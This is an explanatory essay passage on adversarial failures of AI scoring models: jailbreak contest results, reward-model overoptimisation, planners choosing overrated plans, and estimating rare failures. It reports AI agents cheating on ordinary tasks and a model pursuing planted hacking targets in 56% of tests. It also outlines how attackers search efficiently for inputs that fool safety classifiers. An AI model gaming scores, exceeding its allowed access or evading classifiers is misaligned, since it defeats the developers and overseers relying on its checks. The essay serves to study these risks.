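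Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke at least one model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Hand-written attacks still work, but most people who try them against current models fail, even when prizes are offered.

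### Search without an attacker

A search for such inputs needs candidates and a way to score them, and ordinary training can supply both without anyone intending harm. Developers often train one model to earn high scores from another. If the scoring model greatly overrates certain texts, training rewards the first model for producing them. FAR.AI argued in a 2023 essay that this makes adversarial weaknesses a problem for alignment as well as for security.

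Searching through more replies can improve the result at first and then ruin it, even if the scorer stays the same. Suppose a scorer judges nearly all replies correctly, and their scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One reply in a million is worthless but wrongly gets a 10. If a system generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, it will typically keep a good reply that scores about 2.5, and the chance that it keeps a worthless one is only 0.01%. If it generates ten million replies, about ten will be worthless replies that score 10, while the best correctly scored reply will get only a little above 5, so the system will almost certainly choose a worthless one.

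One reply to this argument relies on the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. In Su and colleagues' formula, a reward r multiplies a reply's original probability by e^(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If overrated replies have a combined original probability of p and score Δ points more than ordinary ones, they begin to dominate when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\tau} > \ln\frac{1}{p} .$$

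For meaningless text with a combined probability of 10^−20, the right-hand side is 46. With an advantage of 10 points, the penalty prevents a takeover if τ is 1 but not if it is 0.1. For fluent flattery with a combined probability of one in a thousand, the right-hand side is 7, so the same advantage leads to a takeover even if τ is 1. The penalty therefore protects much better against meaningless text than against natural text that the scorer overrates.

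A model in training would also practically never generate a string with a probability of 10^−20, so it would earn no reward for one. It could still gradually learn to produce such strings if slightly strange replies earned slightly higher scores. A direct gradient search isn't limited to strings the model is likely to generate, which makes it more dangerous to use against an imperfect scorer.

Another remedy is to retest the best-scoring candidates on new material, as Timm and colleagues did with their jailbreaks. In their first stage, a combination had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain. A combination with a true success rate of 20% would pass by luck about 6% of the time, but would have almost no chance of reaching 75% on the final set of 72 requests. Retesting removes such lucky candidates, but not those whose style makes the scorer rate them too highly every time.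 Only a different scorer or a person could detect those.

The argument also applies to a planner, a system that generates many possible plans and carries out the one it rates highest. The planner's own value estimate acts as the scorer, so no second model is needed. A plan may rank first because it is good or because the planner badly overestimates its value, and the second explanation becomes more likely as the planner considers more plans.

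A planner doesn't have to search this way. Someone choosing a holiday considers a few sensible options and does not look for the brochure that would impress them most. A planner could consider only plans that resemble ones that have worked before, or choose at random from the best 1% instead of taking the very best. Choosing at random from the best 1% makes picking an overrated plan at most 100 times as likely as choosing at random from all the plans. If one plan in a million is overrated, the chance of picking one is at most one in ten thousand.

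A planner that accounts for errors in its estimates could also treat an extreme score as a warning. In the earlier example, an accurate score of 10 would occur about once in 10^23 cases, so a plan that scores 10 is almost certainly overrated. But if overrated plans scored 4 instead, accurately rated plans would reach that score about 30 times as often as overrated ones, and the score alone would not be a useful warning. A planner that avoids extreme scores also gives up some excellent plans, which developers who compete on performance may be reluctant to accept.

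There is good evidence that scoring models have such weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute attacked classifiers, which are scorers of a kind, and found text that made them rate harmful questions as harmless. The OpenAI safety model in *Claudini* has a similar role. A developer who used one of these models to reward another would be training against a scorer with known weaknesses. In both cases, though, people set up a search to find the errors, so the results don't show that ordinary training would reach the same inputs.

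The clearest cases without an attacker involve shortcuts that people can understand. Gray Swan found that AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks at rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This shows that models can pursue a score in ways their designers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that training drifts towards meaningless text, and the penalty calculation suggests that readable exploits would usually appear first.

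### One failure in a billion

If nobody searches for a failure, it happens only when ordinary use triggers it by chance. Consider a model that fails on one query in a billion and receives a billion queries a day. It will fail about once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^9} \approx 63\% .$$

If a model fails on one in a billion typical queries, testing it on a million of them before release would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. The developer would need about three billion test queries without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. A failure can therefore go undetected in testing and still occur hundreds of times a year.

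An attacker who guessed at random from ordinary queries would need about 693 million attempts for an even chance of success. An attacker who can tell when an input has come closer to causing the failure can need far fewer. Suppose the search can be divided into nine steps, and one variation in ten completes each step. About 22 attempts give a 90% chance of completing a step, so nine steps take about 200 attempts. The real search against Anthropic's classifiers was much harder, but its 660,000 queries would still be less than a thousandth of one day's traffic in this example.

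An attacker who finds an input that causes the failure every time can also reuse it. Sending it 1,000 times a day would cause 1,000 failures, compared with the one a day that happens by accident. The rate of one in a billion describes ordinary traffic and is almost useless for predicting how often a user who chooses the input will cause the failure.

The contrast is even greater for meaningless strings, which would matter only because something can search for them. If one in 10^30 of all twenty-token strings overrode a default, a billion random strings a day would take about 10^21 days to produce one, far longer than the age of the universe. Yet about 10^72 of the roughly 10^102 possible strings would work.

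Developers would like to measure rare failures without waiting for them. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, worked in 2025 on estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that such methods typically cover only specific features of the output. Their own method, RARETRAP, scores the whole response and needs no access to the model's internals. It breaks one very rare event F into a series of increasingly severe events F₁, F₂ and so on, ending with F itself:

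$$P(F) = P(F_1)\; P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

The method starts with a random set of prompts and keeps, say, the tenth that produce the most severe responses. It makes variations of these prompts, discards any whose responses are less severe than the current threshold, and keeps the worst tenth again. If each stage has a probability of one tenth, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 prompts per stage, this takes about 9,000 prompts. Random testing would need ten billion prompts to see the event ten times.

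Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on excessive length, sometimes with as few as 200 prompts. They did not test refusal. Length suits the method because it can increase in small steps, so a search can tell which prompts are getting closer. This isn't possible if a model refuses every prompt in the same way until one succeeds.

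RARETRAP builds its prompts by turning random numbers into tokens using another language model's vocabulary, and the choice of that model can also change the estimates considerably. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often failures would occur in real use.

A developer trying to measure a failure and an attacker trying to find it both depend on intermediate signs of progress. If the failure gives no sign until it happens, both tasks are harder, and a large enough volume of ordinary traffic may reveal it before either of them does.
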